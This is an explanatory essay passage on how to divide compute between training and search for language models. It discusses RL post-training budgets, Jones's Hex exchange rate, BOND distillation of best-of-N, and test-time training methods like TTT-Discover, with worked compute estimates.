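Reinforcement learning already includes the operations of search, because the policy must generate answers and something must score them before the weights can change. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) studied how to divide a fixed training budget among sampling, scoring and updating. They trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems using GRPO with LoRA updates, sampling two solutions per problem. For a 3-billion-parameter policy, they compared three rule-based rewards with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model and a less compute-intensive imitation of one.

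The runs with the highest training rewards used about 0.72 of the compute budget for updates when the reward was rule-based, and about 0.44 when it came from the PRM. The study's compute formula produces almost the same gap by itself, so the gap is weak evidence that a policy needs less updating when it has a PRM. Suppose sampling one token takes 1 unit of compute, and an update takes three times as much as a forward pass, less the study's small discount for LoRA. An update then takes about 2.6 units per token, and having the larger PRM read the token takes 2.3.

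| Reward | Sampling | Updates | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 28% | 72% | Almost nothing |
| PRM | 17% | 44% | 39% |

In both rows, the policy gets 2.6 units of updating for each unit of sampling. The PRM uses a large part of the budget, which makes the update share smaller. Wilhelm and Kao also conclude that the lower share is not evidence that PRMs require less learning.

They also don't claim that either number holds generally. They used one family of models, one training algorithm and few repeated runs, and the best split with a PRM changed with the size of the policy. They fitted several kinds of curve to predict each run's reward from its update share, but when they pooled the data from all model sizes, none predicted held-out runs as well as guessing the average.

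The best split also depended on the measure of success. The setting with the most updating had the highest accuracy, or tied for it, under all five rewards on 500 problems from GSM8K and MATH. A separate judge graded the reasoning for three of the rewards and scored the middle setting highest each time. With the PRM, for example, the low, middle and high settings scored 0.743, 0.761 and 0.746. These differences are small, and so are those in accuracy. The best runs ranged from 69.8% to 71.4%, while the standard error for 500 problems is about 2 percentage points.

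The PRM run had the highest accuracy, 71.4%, but the simplest reward, which only checked the final answer, reached 70.8%. The difference is three problems in 500, for about two fifths of the budget. Verifiability makes training cheaper here because an answer key scores solutions at almost no cost, but this saving doesn't extend to search on new problems, which have no key.

### An exchange rate from board games

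In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training could replace search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method that learns by playing against itself, and saved 2,800 versions during training. He then let the saved networks search trees of 1 to 512 positions per move on a 9×9 board.

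With ten times as much training compute, a player needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well, until there was no search left to cut. Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training. On reflection, he thought the key difference was that search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

His exchange rate adds something to the break-even formula, which treats the training run as a fixed purchase. If T is the training compute and S is the search compute per move, the rate makes S proportional to T^(−1.18). Over n moves, the total T + nS is lowest when

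T = 1.18 · nS.

The total compute needed to reach a given strength is then lowest when training uses slightly more than all future search combined. A program that will play a few games should rely mostly on search, and one that will play millions should have far more training.

The number 1.18 shouldn't be applied to language models. Hex has simple rules and an exact result, and Snell and colleagues found that in mathematics the exchange rate between test-time compute and model size depends on the difficulty of the problem. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies a simplified theoretical model in which the rate also varies. In that model, extra samples are a better use of compute than extra training if the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, and their advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

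### Training on the results of search

AlphaZero also turns search into training. At each move, a tree search plays better than the network would alone. The network then trains on those better games, which makes the next search stronger. Repeating this cycle is called *expert iteration*, with the search as the expert. Jones's networks learned perfect play on the nine-by-nine board this way in under three hours on a single graphics card.

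The simplest version for language models is to finetune on the answers that best-of-N selects, but this kept little of search's gain in the AlpacaFarm study. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) suggests why and proposes a better method, which aims for a policy whose single answer is as good as the best of N.

They start from the distribution that best-of-N produces. As the formula for best-of-N showed, an answer that outscores a fraction u of the reference model's samples appears in proportion to π_ref · uᴺ⁻¹. This can be rewritten as

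π_ref(y | x) · exp((N − 1) · log u),

which is the exact solution π* of KL-penalised training with log u as the reward and β = 1/(N − 1). Best-of-N therefore has a training objective of its own, and N sets the strength of the penalty. The reward log u depends only on rank, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter. It also does more to discourage bad answers than to encourage excellent ones. Moving from the 10th percentile to the 50th adds 1.61, while moving from the 50th to the 90th adds only 0.59. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the policy less likely to exploit the reward model's mistakes, though an answer that the model overrates will still have a high rank.

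The distance between the policy π and the best-of-N distribution π_BoN can be measured in two directions. Finetuning on selected samples minimises KL(π_BoN ‖ π), which penalises the policy for missing anything that best-of-N would return. The policy can then spread its probability too widely and include mediocre answers. The reverse, KL(π ‖ π_BoN), penalises the policy for writing answers that best-of-N would rarely return, and can make it collapse onto a few answers. BOND minimises a weighted average of the two. In a test on news summaries with N = 8, equal weights brought the policy close to the best-of-N distribution by both measures. The summaries ranked about as high as with the reverse divergence alone, and clearly higher than with finetuning on selected samples.

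A large N would require a lot of compute for each training prompt, so BOND works in rounds. If a policy already writes best-of-2 answers, taking the better of two gives best-of-4. After ten perfect rounds, one answer would be as good as the best of 1,024 from the original policy. Real rounds are imperfect, and the risk of reward overoptimization grows with each round, as it does with a larger N. Sessa and colleagues report that, on Gemma models, BOND reached higher rewards than standard reinforcement learning for the same divergence from the starting policy.

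The compute needed for such *distillation* is easy to estimate when the model is finetuned on selected samples. Suppose the team runs best-of-16 on 50,000 training prompts, with the policy and scorer from the first example. The search takes 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, about ten times as many as finetuning on the 50,000 selected samples. Running best-of-16 for users instead would take 4.3 × 10¹⁴ extra operations per query, so distillation takes less compute in total after about 56,000 queries. That is only slightly more than the number of training prompts, because most of the compute for distillation goes to running the same search on those prompts in advance.

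If distillation works, the policy matches the typical quality of selected answers while generating only one, and it needs no scorer. But search checks the candidate answers to the question at hand. With eight attempts and a perfect selector, the even model from the earlier example went from 30% to 94%. To match that, a distilled policy would have to be right 94% of the time on its first attempt at problems it has never seen, and if its answer ignores that Ann and Ben can swap places, no scorer catches the mistake. It may be unable to learn that much, since judging a solution is often easier than writing one. The team also can no longer draw more samples for a hard question or quickly replace a faulty scorer.

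### Training on a single problem

The break-even formula assumes that many queries share one training run, but some recent systems train on a single problem while trying to solve it, and keep the solution instead of the model. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to open problems in mathematics, fast GPU code and other tasks where a program can grade every attempt on a continuous scale. In each of 50 rounds, its method, TTT-Discover, makes 512 attempts and then updates the weights. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a full run of 25,600 attempts costs about $500.

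Each attempt can start from an earlier solution, which a rule much like the one in Monte Carlo tree search selects. The training objective is also unusual, because the aim is one outstanding solution and the average doesn't matter. It maximises

log E[exp(βR)],

where R is the reward. Suppose one policy always earns 0.8, while another earns 0.5 in 99 attempts out of 100 and 1.0 in the other. Ordinary reinforcement learning prefers the first. With β = 30, the objective is 24.0 for the first and 25.4 for the second, so it prefers the policy that occasionally excels.

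On one programming task, the fastest program from 25,600 independent attempts ran in 5,390 microseconds on an H100 processor. With the same number of attempts, TTT-Discover found a program that ran in 1,161 microseconds, faster than the best human entry at 1,371. But TTT-Discover both trained the model and built on earlier solutions, while the independent attempts did neither, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two led to the faster program.

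Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, separated the effect of search from that of weight updates by running the same search without the updates. They also tried a third option, in which the model keeps written notes on what has worked and failed and reads them before later attempts. The table gives the results with gpt-oss-120b on three mathematical problems. Each score is the bound that the best construction proves.

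| Method | Erdős's overlap problem (lower is better) | First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 25,600 independent attempts | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| Search that builds on earlier solutions | 0.380945 | 1.505966 | 0.953682 |
| The same search with weight updates | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| The same search with written notes | 0.380862 | 1.502745 | 0.960784 |

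Weight updates improved the search on all three problems, but notes improved it slightly more and used much less compute. With an 8-billion-parameter model, training on one problem took 26 to 33 × 10¹⁸ operations, about three times as many as the whole training run in the break-even example. The version with notes took 4 to 6 × 10¹⁸.

The margins are small, and Liu and colleagues took the results for weight updates from the original papers instead of repeating those runs. On the second inequality, the smaller model did worse with notes and training together than with neither, so either the two interfere or single runs vary a lot. *HarnessTTT* (2026) also reports a contrary result. Its system trains one model to write the program that directs a second, frozen model. For the same number of attempts, updating the first model's weights gave better results earlier than updating the text it reads.

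A few training updates may be worse than none. Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, compared best-of-64 with a training run of one to five updates, using 320 attempts for each across the same five graphics-processor tasks. Best-of-64 found a correct program faster than the reference for every task. After training, only 30.6% of attempts were correct and faster, down from 53.3% before. Those two percentages are the fair comparison, because best-of-64 is scored on its best attempt and the trained model on its average. Barnes attributes the decline to the policy settling on mediocre early successes. The run also trained on five tasks together and for far fewer steps than TTT-Discover.

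*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains a small model to suggest ideas, which a much larger model with fixed weights carries out. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) trains a model on the tree of past attempts so that its weights store the search history. The tree may not fit in a prompt, since one with three branches at each of eight levels has over 6,000 nodes. AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, generates millions of variants of a hard problem and trains on them before trying to prove the original in Lean. Its silver-medal-level result at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took several days of computation, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025).

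These methods change the weights, as finetuning does, but they need fresh compute for every problem, as search does. They are worth the expense when a single solution is valuable enough, such as a faster program that will run millions of times. They also depend on verifiability more than the other methods compared here do. TTT-Discover makes 25,600 attempts and gives the most weight to those that score highest. If a preference model did the grading, the top-scoring attempts would often be overrated answers, and each update would make such answers more common.
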